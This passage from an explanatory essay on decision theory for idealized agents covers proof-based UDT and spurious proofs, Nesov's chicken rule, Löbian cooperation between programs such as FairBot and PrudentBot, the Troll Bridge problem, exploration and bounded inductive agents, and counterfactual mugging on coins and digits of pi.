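2. The algorithm starts with the best outcome. It will therefore return either X or an act earlier on the list that PA also proves to lead to the best outcome.
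3. It can't return X. If it did, PA could follow its steps and prove that it returns X. PA would then be inconsistent, because it also proves the opposite.
4. So it returns the earlier act. Since it really performs this act, the conditional about it is no longer hypothetical, and the best outcome follows.

The algorithm therefore either gets the best outcome or has no act that PA proves it won't perform. In the second case it can't find a spurious proof, because every such proof relies on showing that it won't perform some act. Either way, it gets the best outcome that PA can prove for any of its acts. With the two bills, it first looks for a proof that some act yields $10, finds the genuine proof that taking the ten does, and takes the ten.

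Soares and Fallenstein say that this argument needs PA to be consistent. Consistency is enough if PA can check every step of the algorithm. If the algorithm consults an oracle, PA may be unable to confirm that no earlier proof exists. The argument then needs PA to be sound, meaning that PA proves nothing false. Slepnev changed "inconsistent" to "unsound" in a similar argument after a reader corrected him.

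The guarantee does not cover the program that always plays Low. PA proves that this program never returns Med, and no contradiction follows, because the program returns Low whatever the algorithm recommends.

### Doing what one proves one will not do

Nesov suggested a more direct repair. The agent first checks whether PA proves that it will not perform some act, and if it finds such a proof, it performs that act at once. People who work on these agents call this "playing chicken with the universe". If PA is sound, the agent never finds such a proof, because it would then perform the act and PA would have proved something false.

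This rule blocks the derivation about the two bills. Suppose again that P is provable, so PA proves that the ten yields $0. PA also proves, from the code for the surroundings, that the ten yields $10, so PA proves that the agent does not take ten. The new rule then makes the agent take ten, assuming it checks that act first. Line 3 of the derivation no longer holds, and PA can't prove "if P is provable, then P" this way.

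Slepnev used the rule in a 2011 post, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. After making the check, his agent finds a provable value for each act and takes the act with the highest value. He shows that it takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is perfect. From the code for the boxes alone, PA proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. If PA also proved that taking one box yields $42, it would prove that the agent does not take one box. The rule would then make the agent take one box, so PA would have proved something false, which is impossible if PA is sound. The agent therefore finds only the two correct values, but it can't prove this about itself because PA can't prove its own soundness.

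The two repairs are closely related. Benson-Tilsen considers agents that search for each act's value separately, in environments where every act has a provable value. He proves that such an agent is sure to choose well, whatever the acts are worth, only if its search for each act starts with a value at least as high as any possible outcome. If PA proved that an agent searching this way avoids an act, the agent would assign that act the highest value and might perform it, as under Nesov's rule. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports that a related result, for agents defined in provability logic, should hold for both repairs.

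Benson-Tilsen has reservations about Nesov's rule because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He is also unsure whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule. But his theorem suggests there may be no better option for an agent that can ask an oracle what is provable.

### Cooperation between different programs

Löb's theorem can also help agents. Programs that read each other's code can cooperate without requiring each other to be exact copies. They could try simulating each other, but each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and so on forever.

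In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues study FairBot, a program that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Suppose two programmers write FairBots in different languages. Let F be "the first cooperates with the second" and G be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. If G is provable, then F, because of how the first program works.
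2. If F is provable, then G, because of how the second program works.
3. If "F and G" is provable, then F is provable and so is G.
4. So if "F and G" is provable, then F and G are both true.
5. PA can prove line 4, so by Löb's theorem it proves "F and G".

Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and receive 2. Slepnev had proved this earlier in an unpublished draft.

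The programs cooperate because each needs a proof to cooperate and defects by default, though it would seem just as consistent for both to find no proof and defect. If each instead defected only if it found a proof that the other defects, the same five lines would show that both defect.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as PA is sound. But it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, where it could have defected and collected 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The payoffs are:

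| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot receives | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot receives | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot searches for the extra proof in a stronger theory, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because PA does not prove that this program cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it could no longer cooperate with itself.

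Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to answer readers who may think it unkind to exploit a program that always cooperates. A person with a cold could be said to be in a prisoner's dilemma with the virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something that would put him in hospital. Nobody thinks he should repay the virus by infecting his friends.

No program, PrudentBot included, can be the best against every opponent. For any program, somebody can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program. Barasz and colleagues found several further obstacles to defining a best program, even within the narrower class that includes FairBot and PrudentBot.

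FairBot as defined has to determine whether a proof of any length exists. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch limits the search to proofs up to a length k and proves that two copies of this version cooperate once k is large enough. *Math for AI safety* reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by machine.

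Programs can avoid the endless simulation without using proofs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), by Caspar Oesterheld, also considers a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its action. If the probability is 1 per cent, a chain of simulations between two such programs ends after about 100 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and the others copy it. Oesterheld shows that such programs also cooperate with programs that search for proofs.

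This is the main success of reasoning by proof, but it gives limited support to FDT. A follower of CDT who must submit a program to such a tournament also has good reason to submit FairBot, because her opponent's program will read it and respond. She needs no logical counterfactual to see this. Barasz and colleagues also caution that their results do not yet imply that intelligent and rational agents will cooperate, because the players must exchange their code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations.

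### Acts with no provable result

Soares and Fallenstein's version of proof-based UDT can't run on any computer. It needs an oracle that can tell, for any sentence, whether PA proves it, and such an oracle could solve the halting problem. They accept this because they mean the algorithm to define the best act, not to find it in practice. Slepnev's first agent avoided the oracle by searching only proofs up to a fixed length. He later objected that the decision problem doesn't determine what that length should be.

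Even with an oracle, the algorithm ignores an act if PA can't prove anything about its outcome. Suppose that going left pays $5, and that going right pays $10 if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent and nothing otherwise. Nearly all mathematicians believe the axioms are consistent, but if they are, PA can't prove it. So the algorithm finds a proof that going left pays $5 but no proof that going right pays $10, and it goes left.

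Such gaps arise when several agents search for proofs about each other. If an opponent will defect unless it finds a certain proof, the agent may need to show that the opponent finds none, but PA can't prove any sentence unprovable, because doing so would prove its own consistency. Slepnev's 2011 agent breaks down when some act has no provable value. When a commenter suggested counting such acts as worth zero, Slepnev agreed that this would work but didn't want to call the resulting choice optimal, because these cases are common in games between unlike players and he had no good solution for them.

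Finding every relevant proof does not guarantee a good result either. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9 and trusts it to foresee this. The agent proves that she writes 9 and that its best reply is 1. It gets $1 and she gets $9, although the agent can predict her perfectly and she understands only roughly how it works.

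Chance causes further trouble, because if one act pays $30 or nothing on the toss of a coin, PA can't prove which amount it will pay. The agent could look for proofs about average payoffs instead, but in general it would need the expected utility of each act conditional on performing it. For an act that the agent knows it won't perform, this again means dividing by zero. A little uncertainty need not help, since, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the choice between five and ten can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about that case.

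An agent can also give high probabilities to true conditionals and still choose badly. A commenter on Slepnev's first post imagined an agent choosing between two acts, the first of which would pay $1,000 and the second $5. The agent gives a probability of 99 per cent to "if I take the first, I get $1" and to "if I take the second, I get $5", so it takes the second and receives $5. Both conditionals are then true, but the first is true only because the agent didn't take the first act.

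## The troll at the bridge

An agent can protect itself from spurious proofs by searching from the best outcome down, or by following Nesov's rule of performing any act it proves it will not perform. Such an agent can still reach a strange conclusion about crossing a bridge. Abram Demski presents the problem in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

An agent wants to get across a river. A troll under the bridge will blow it up, with the agent on it, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. The agent can also stay off the bridge and take a worse route through the stream. Its logic is PA, and its payoffs are:

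| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses | 10 | −10 |
| Agent stays off | 0 | 0 |

The agent's program looks for the best payoff first:

```
if PA proves "if I cross, I get 10", cross
otherwise, if PA proves "if I stay off, I get 10", stay off
otherwise, if PA proves "if I cross, I get 0", cross
otherwise, stay off
```

If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that crossing yields 10. The agent would then cross for no good reason, and the troll would punish it.

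Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. From its program, it crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0.
4. Neither payoff is compatible with −10, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
5. Since anything follows from a false supposition, PA also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10". The first line of the program then makes the agent cross, and PA can confirm this.
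6. PA therefore proves both that the agent crosses and that it does not, so PA is inconsistent.
7. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
8. So if PA proves B, then B is true. PA can reproduce this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves B.
9. PA also proves that staying off pays 0. If PA is consistent, it does not prove that crossing pays 0 or 10, so the agent stays off.

In the post, Demski first supposes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem inside that supposition. A reader pointed out that this is not valid in general. The order used here avoids the problem, and Demski also gives it in the discussion.

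Demski objects to the agent's reason for staying off the bridge, not to the decision itself. PA can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proofs can't establish that the bridge is safe. But he thinks the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and instead it is certain that the bridge would blow up. It also reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing.

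A commenter noticed that the proof fails if the last line of the program is "otherwise, cross". Demski replied that the troll could also blow up the bridge whenever the agent reaches that line. He had not checked this variant in detail, but he thought it would be worrying anyway if an agent's good sense depended on its default action.

The problem began as an objection to another way of defining logical counterfactuals, based on Garrabrant's conjecture that the lengths of proofs could show what would follow from an act. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a version without the troll, in which one act yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and the other yields 5. It argues that we should trust our intuition that the bad result is not a real consequence of the first act, even though a proof leads from the act to the result.

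### A risk the agent cannot weigh

Demski shows that an agent that uses probabilities and conditions on its own acts still stays off the bridge, even though an expected-value calculation might seem to favour crossing. If the agent thought there was a 1 per cent chance that its logic was faulty, that calculation would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 and staying off at 0.

This agent gives probability zero to anything that its logic refutes. It chooses as follows:

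- If it gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses.
- If it gives staying off a probability of zero, it stays off.
- Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected utility, conditional on that act, and stays off if the two are equal.

The first two rules are a form of Nesov's rule. Under them, the agent can never be certain that it will avoid an act, so it never divides by zero. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule.

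Suppose the agent's logic proves the claim that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses. The agent is certain of whatever its logic proves, so it expects −10 conditional on crossing and 0 from staying off. Since crossing has the lower expected utility, the agent must have crossed because of the first rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. This shows that if the claim is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the claim is therefore provable, and the agent stays off.

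The size of the loss doesn't affect the agent's decision. If the loss were only 0.000001, crossing would be worthwhile at any probability of safety above about one in ten million. The agent would still not cross, because it assigns zero probability to a safe crossing.

The agent in this proof is logically omniscient, but Demski argues that an agent only has to accept the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. A commenter doubted that Löb's theorem would apply to an agent with a limited search. Demski answered that Critch's bounded version of the theorem should suffice, though it needs further assumptions. He also claims that an agent using a logical inductor and facing a long series of such bridges might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then one day find the Löbian proof and stop crossing. He omits the proof of this claim, so it is less secure than the other two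 results.

### Is it wrong to stay off?

Both agents judge an act by adding "I do this" to what they already know and working out what follows. EDT recommends the same procedure, and Demski regards Troll Bridge as a better version of the smoking lesion. Crossing is a symptom of faulty logic, as smoking is a symptom of the lesion, and in each case the agent avoids the symptom although this does nothing about the underlying fault. On this view, conditioning on an act is the wrong way to suppose it. The agent should keep its opinion of its own logic fixed while it imagines crossing. If p is the probability of a fault, crossing is then worth

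10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p

which is positive whenever p is less than one half.

He compares the mistake to that of a chess player who sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so she decides against it. Her mistake is to treat the move as evidence that she is a poor player before working out whether the move is good.

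Several readers thought the agent's reasoning was sound. One argued roughly that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe, and so have proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, so the bridge will blow up. Demski agreed that this isn't obviously absurd. Some defenders of proof-based agents go further and say that such an agent may reasonably treat the consistency of PA as depending on its act. On this view, the troll is punishing something that isn't a fault, so the problem is unfair. Demski accepts that the force of the example depends almost entirely on this point. Another commenter suggested a compromise in which the agent's conditional is right for an observer but not for the agent itself. An observer who knows the program and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion.

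The defence works better for the proof-based agent than for the probabilistic one. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot take a calculated risk, so if it crosses, something has gone wrong. The probabilistic agent was designed to take such risks. It has no independent evidence that crossing is foolish, and it becomes certain of disaster only through an argument that starts by supposing that disaster is provable.

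It is harder to say what should replace conditioning. All of Demski's examples use some form of Nesov's rule, but dropping the rule would bring back the spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. He considers that the problem may be too hard to solve and that agents will have to live with it. In the discussion, he also defends his own proposal that an agent should learn from experience what its actions lead to, and keep those expectations even where they conflict with what it can prove about actions it doesn't take. If it has crossed many similar bridges safely, it should expect to cross the next one safely too. He acknowledges that giving up the link with proof is a sacrifice, but thinks any solution to Troll Bridge will need something like it.

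### Acting at random to find out

An agent can learn from experience only about acts that it sometimes performs. If it always takes the $5 bill because it believes that the $10 bill would bring it nothing, it never discovers its mistake. A standard remedy in machine learning is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent acts at random at some small rate, often written ε. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose between the bills in 1 per cent of cases. In 10,000 choices it will take the $10 bill about 50 times, receive $10 each time, and correct its belief.

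Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about the others. They suggest that an agent should do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do, which makes random exploration similar to Nesov's rule.

Exploration also helps an agent that takes its probabilities from a logical inductor. Such an agent compares acts by conditional probability, and the trouble lies in the division. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.0001 to "I take the ten and get nothing". If it almost never takes the ten, it might give "I take the ten" a probability of only 0.00011, and then

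P(nothing | ten) = 0.0001 / 0.00011 ≈ 0.91

The first number tends to zero over a long series of choices, because the sentence can be refuted every time. But the second number, the probability of taking the ten, may shrink just as fast, and then the ratio can stay high. Exploration keeps the second number near 0.005. The ratio is then 0.02, and it falls toward zero as the first number does. A logical inductor can therefore learn what happens when the agent takes an action at random.

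This may differ from what happens when the agent does the same thing on purpose. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an exploring agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants a guard who would not steal even if the guard could get away with it. An occasional random theft may be profitable, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think a single anomaly is worth punishing. An agent that learned from this that stealing is profitable, and made it a policy, would not get the job.

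The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor knows what the agent usually does but can't foresee its random choices. The payoffs it observes are then:

| The agent usually takes | One box pays | Both boxes pay |
|---|---|---|
| one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

In both rows, taking both boxes looks better by $1,000. An agent that starts by taking one box will learn to take both, after which the large box is nearly always empty. More exploration reinforces this choice, because the agent gets nothing each time it tries one box. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* argues that exploration generally fails when predictors can't tell that the agent is exploring. It recommends letting an early stage of the logical inductor decide when to explore. A predictor with modest computing power could reproduce that stage and so foresee the exploration.

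A troll can also interfere with exploration. If it counts random exploration as a dumb reason to cross and blows up the bridge every time, a learner that starts out pessimistic will never find out that a deliberate crossing is safe. Demski's later post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) treats this as a milder problem than the original because it defeats only some learners. A learner that started out optimistic would cross on purpose and keep crossing. The troll could stop that learner too by also blowing up the bridge under anyone without a record of safe crossings, but then nobody could ever build up a record. An agent that fails every time it tries to cross is right to stop trying, whereas the agent in the original problem stays off a bridge that would have held.

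### Hypotheses that must keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that learns from its own rewards without having to consider what another act would have brought. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, states an estimate of its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent did not take.

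The agent draws on a collection of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time limit. A hypothesis here is a program that recommends an option for each decision and names a reward for it, called its promise. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

- It does not overestimate. Its average estimate, minus its average reward, is at most zero in the limit.
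- It covers every hypothesis. Either the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on only finitely many occasions, or the agent has tested it and found it wanting. A test is a round in which the agent does what the hypothesis recommends. Over the tests, the total of rewards minus promises must fall without limit.

So the agent can't go on ignoring an attractive promise unless it keeps trying the recommendation and keeps being disappointed.

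Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, such as 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again.

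Suppose the $10 bill is worth 1 and the $5 bill 0.5, and a hypothesis recommending the five has been winning with bids of 0.5. Another hypothesis recommends the ten and promises 1, but has no money. Its allowance builds up until it has slightly more than 0.5. It bids all of this, wins, and receives 1. It can now bid 1 in the next round, and it gets its money back every time, so the agent takes the ten from then on. A third hypothesis might predict that the ten pays nothing, which was the conclusion of the spurious proof. Its promise is 0, so it can't outbid the others, and the agent ignores it.

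The agent tries an option when a hypothesis has enough wealth to back it, so randomness plays no part. Oesterheld and colleagues considered using a logical inductor's probabilities to maximise expected utility instead, but Garrabrant had pointed out in 2017 that this runs into the problem of counterfactuals. Random choices would help, but Oesterheld and colleagues did not want rationality to depend on an agent's access to randomness that its environment can't predict.

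One of their examples shows why it is useful to leave the other rewards undefined. An agent can take a safe option worth 0.5, or a second option that gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe one in this very problem, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew what both options were worth and took the better one would contradict itself, because whichever option it was going to take, the other would be worth more. A bounded inductive agent avoids this contradiction. The hypothesis "take the safe option and get 0.5" is correct whenever the agent follows it, while the second option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take the safe option in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

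Researchers who study learning often judge an agent by its regret, the difference between what it received and what the best option would have given it. By that standard the agent in this example does badly forever, because each time it takes 0.5, the other option was apparently worth 1. Oesterheld and colleagues think the standard is at fault, and support this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the first option is worth 1/4 + p/2 to an agent that chooses it with probability p, and the second is always worth p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option receives 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes the second has no regret but receives only 0.25.

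In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, their agents learn to take one box. This follows from a general theorem that if some easily identified option yields at least a certain reward whenever the agent takes it, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least that large. When the predictor is perfect, taking one box always yields $1,000,000. A hypothesis that recommends taking both boxes and predicts a reward of $1,001,000 receives only $1,000 each time it is tested, and soon runs out of money. The theorem doesn't cover a predictor who knows only the agent's habits, because the agent might then take one box and find it empty.

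Oesterheld and colleagues observe that their agents generally act as EDT recommends in such problems, though without using conditional probabilities. The agents should nevertheless cross Demski's bridge if PA is consistent and the troll follows its original rule. Crossing then gives a reward of 10 whenever they try it, and the argument that the reward is −10 supports only a very low promise. They would still stay off the bridge if the troll blew it up at every test.

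The theory is less informative about how two such agents will treat each other. In the prisoner's dilemma from an earlier section, each player can be sure of getting 1 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a pair of their agents can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives both players more than this on average. They may cooperate steadily, for 2 each, even though each agent cares only about its reward in the current round. In the proof's construction, an agent tests the hypothesis "defect and get 3" only in rounds when its opponent is also defecting, so it gets 1 each time and the hypothesis fails. But another pair could satisfy the criterion equally well while defecting together in 99 rounds out of 100, for an average of 1.01 each, so the result gives no reason to expect cooperation.

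In more recent work on learning in Newcomb's problem, the learners in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* compare policies by their worst expected results, so they still need beliefs about what would happen under policies they don't follow. Bounded inductive agents avoid this only because they have an endless supply of decisions to learn from. The theory doesn't constrain what they do in the first million rounds, so it doesn't help an agent that meets the troll only once.

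## A bet on a digit that has already been computed

An agent who meets a problem only once can't learn from earlier rounds, but she can ask what she would have agreed to before she knew the outcome. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) tests this idea. An honest and reliable predictor tells an agent that he tossed a fair coin and it landed tails, so he is asking her for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, provided he expected her to hand over the $100 on tails. She will never meet him again, and her decision will have no other consequences.

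Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss she knows that the coin landed tails, and paying simply costs her $100.

If she had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused, which would have made paying cheaper than refusing. Nesov rules this out by having her learn of the game only after the coin has landed.

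### The case for keeping the $100

Someone who updates on what she knows would refuse to pay, reasoning as follows. The coin landed tails, so heads now has a probability of zero, but the figure of $4,950 assumed a probability of one half. Paying can't change how the coin fell, and there will be no later game in which a reputation for paying might help. She would gladly have signed a contract beforehand, but she didn't, so she has no reason to act as if she had. After noting these restrictions, one commenter on Nesov's post wrote, "I can't see any reason to part with my hard earned cash."

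Another commenter replied by imagining that the coin had landed heads. The predictor tells the agent that he would have given her $10,000, but he found that she would have refused to pay on tails. She would then wish she were someone who pays, and she can be such a person only if she pays when asked. This shows that the disposition to pay is worth having before the toss. Someone who refuses can accept that and still deny that paying is rational after the toss, much as Schwarz separates the best design for an agent from the best choice in a given situation.

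A follower of CDT refuses to pay because paying would cause her to lose $100 and bring about nothing good. As in Newcomb's problem, she would bind herself in advance if she could. But Soares and Fallenstein point out that this remedy doesn't work against a predictor who copied her program before she changed it. By causal reasoning, a later commitment can't affect what he has already read.

A follower of EDT also refuses, for the same reason that she takes both transparent boxes. Once she knows the coin landed tails, her paying is evidence only that she will be $100 poorer.

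### Choosing before the coin lands

Dai stated the theory that became UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). His agent has source code S and receives an input X, which contains all its memories and observations. It also has a list of programs that might describe its world, with a probability for each. It chooses an output in three steps:

1. Find every place in these programs where the output of S on input X makes a difference. This includes places that call a different program known to return the same output as S.
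2. For each possible output, estimate how the programs would run if S returned it.
3. Return the output with the highest expected utility.

The agent never lowers the probability of a program because of what it has observed. Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a program that runs once for each side of the coin and gives the agent $100 to start with. The final balances are:

| Answer to "tails" | Coin lands tails | Coin lands heads | Average |
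|---|---|---|---|
| pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The agent counts both columns, even after seeing tails, because the predictor's forecast on heads depends on the agent's answer to "tails". It therefore pays the $100. If the predictor is fallible, the agent still pays if paying raises the chance of a favourable forecast by more than one percentage point, since $100 is a hundredth of the prize.

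A follower of FDT pays too. As with the transparent boxes, she varies her function's answer to "tails" and uses the probabilities she had before she looked. TDT's answer is less clear. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* calls it undefined and adds that Yudkowsky argued for paying if the game will be repeated.

Dai's first version chose one output at a time, and he later changed it to choose a whole policy. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the two rules in roughly this form:

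- UDT 1.0: the answer to o = argmax over a of E[ u | I answer o with a ]
- UDT 1.1: the policy = argmax over π of E[ u | my policy is π ]

Here o is an observation, π is a policy, and u is utility. The averages use the agent's prior, the probabilities it held before the observation.

The rules agree about the coin, but they can differ when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button on each of two attempts. It knows which attempt it is on, but it forgets what it pressed the first time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of pressing red on the other attempt, then under UDT 1.0 red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red. Under UDT 1.1, it compares the four possible policies and presses green both times.

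Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea of choosing policies to the philosopher David Gauthier, who recommended it in 1994. They argue that choosing policies can only help, because a policy can always include responding to observations in the usual way, while an agent that always updates cannot follow some policies.

### When the coin is a digit of π

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin with a digit of π. The predictor says he has computed the 10,000th decimal digit and that it is 8. Because the digit is even, he asks for $100. If it had been odd, he would have paid $10,000 to an agent who would pay the $100 when it was even.

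Someone who has not computed the digit gives each parity a probability of one half, so once again a policy of paying seems to be worth $4,950. But unlike the result of a coin toss, the parity of the 10,000th digit of π could not have been different. The digit is even, so the prize was impossible before the predictor made his offer, although the agent didn't know it.

This strengthens the case for refusing. An agent who pays after a coin toss can say that her policy would have made her money if the coin had landed the other way, but one who pays because the digit is 8 can't point to any possible world in which this digit brings her $10,000. Nesov thinks the distinction is mistaken and treats the two cases as essentially the same. He had already stipulated that his coin was deterministic, so it too was always going to land tails.

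The better argument for paying concerns many digits. Suppose an agent who pays whenever the digit is even plays for 1,000 different digits. About half of them will be odd, so she will receive about $5,000,000 and pay about $50,000, while an agent who always refuses will get nothing.

That argument assumes the predictor doesn't choose the digits to suit himself. A commenter objected that the predictor could compute digits beforehand and offer the game only for even ones, collecting $100 every time. Nesov answered that the predictor decides to play without regard to the result. In the comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), a reader proposed that the predictor toss a coin to decide which parity wins. This would make the game fair, but the agent's chance of winning would again come from a coin.

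### Predicting a choice in an impossible case

To play fairly when the digit is odd, the predictor has to know what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. He can't find this out by just running her program. Suppose the bet is on the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and her program pays if the digit is odd and refuses if it is even. When he runs the program, it computes the digit, finds that it is odd and pays, so he doesn't learn what it would do if the digit were even.

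Nesov's predictor instead edits the program by finding the test "is this digit odd?" and replacing its result with "no", then runs the rest. The edited program refuses, so she gets no prize. Nesov admits that the test may be hard to find in obscure code, and suggests that the meaning of the question determines which part to change.

A commenter doubted that there was an objective answer to what an agent would do if such a digit were even, just as there is none to what she would do if 1 were even. On this view, the result depends on how the predictor happens to edit programs, and an agent who knew his method would rewrite her own code to suit it. No single way of making decisions would then be best for every such predictor.

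An agent could also fool a predictor who edits only one test. She could compute the digit by two different methods and pay only if the answers disagree. The answers always agree in reality, so she never pays, but they disagree in the edited copy. The predictor therefore expects her to pay, and she collects $10,000 whenever the digit is odd. To prevent this, he would have to change everything in her program that bears on the digit. As with the product of 678 and 987, it is not obvious where he should stop.

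He could instead ask what she would do if someone *told* her that the digit was even. The commenter accepted that this question has a definite answer, which the predictor can find by giving her program that message. But if she checks the digit, she will find that the message is false, and she may respond to a false message differently than she would to a true one.

Dai suggested that the agent should take the editing into account. When her routine returns "even", she can't tell whether the digit really is even or she is a copy that the predictor has altered. She therefore has a reason to act as if she didn't know the digit, and she can pay without supposing that a truth of arithmetic could have been false. This explanation works only if she can't detect the alteration.

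The predictor avoids the difficulty if he makes his forecast before he or anyone else can compute the digit. He then estimates how likely she is to pay if the digit turns out to be even. He doesn't need to imagine a different arithmetic, because he doesn't yet know whether the digit is even. Once it has been computed, he pays or asks for money according to his forecast. Anyone who doesn't yet know the digit would still value a policy of paying at $4,950.

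### How much to calculate before committing

The obvious time to choose a policy for a bet on a coin is just before the toss. There is no equivalent time for a digit of π, because the digit was always settled and the agent's ignorance of it depends only on how much she has calculated.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes the resulting conflict. A weak agent that can't compute the digit should agree to pay, while a strong agent that finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 should apparently refuse. But if the weak agent designs the strong one, it will want the strong one to pay.

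*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* makes the argument more precise. An AI that can't compute the millionth digit has to write a program that will play the game in its place and have as much computing power as it needs. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay when asked, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that would accept the bet must write a program that pays, even though the program can compute the digit as easily as 2 + 2.

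One response is to commit as early as possible. The trouble with this is that an agent who has calculated nothing has poor probabilities. Suppose that the prize is available only if some remote digit is a 7, and that the predictor asks for $100 if it is any other digit. Consider three agents:

- The first commits before doing any calculation. She has not even worked out that a digit has ten possible values, and gives "it is a 7" a probability of one half.
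- The second commits after a minute's thought, when she has settled on one in ten.
- The third computes the digit before she decides, so she always refuses when asked, and the predictor never pays her.

If one digit in ten is a 7, their average results are:

| Agent | Prize of $500 | Prize of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| commits at once | pays: −$40 | pays: $910 |
| commits after a minute | refuses: $0 | pays: $910 |
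| computes the digit first | refuses: $0 | refuses: $0 |

The agent who commits at once thinks the smaller game is worth 0.5 × $500 − 0.5 × $100 = $200, but it is really worth 0.1 × $500 − 0.9 × $100 = −$40. The agent who computes the digit avoids this mistake but gives up $910 in the larger game.

The right amount of calculation depends on what else would be different if a 7 were some other digit, so it is not always a minute. Suppose a quick test could reveal only whether the digit is odd, and an agent runs it and pays the $100 only if it is. If the digit is 7 and the predictor imagines another odd digit in its place, he expects her to pay and gives her the prize. Her policy is then worth 0.1 × $500 − 0.4 × $100 = $10 on average, which is better than refusing. If he imagines an 8, he expects her to refuse and gives her nothing, but she still pays whenever the digit is 1, 3, 5 or 9, and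 loses $40 on average. She would need a theory of logical counterfactuals, or at least knowledge of the predictor's methods, to decide whether to run the test.

An agent who commits early also shouldn't refuse to calculate afterwards. If somebody offers her the plain bet on an odd digit, accepting blindly is worth $4,950, while computing the digit first and accepting only if it is odd is worth $5,000. Calculating is harmless here because her winnings don't depend on what she would have done if the digit had been even.

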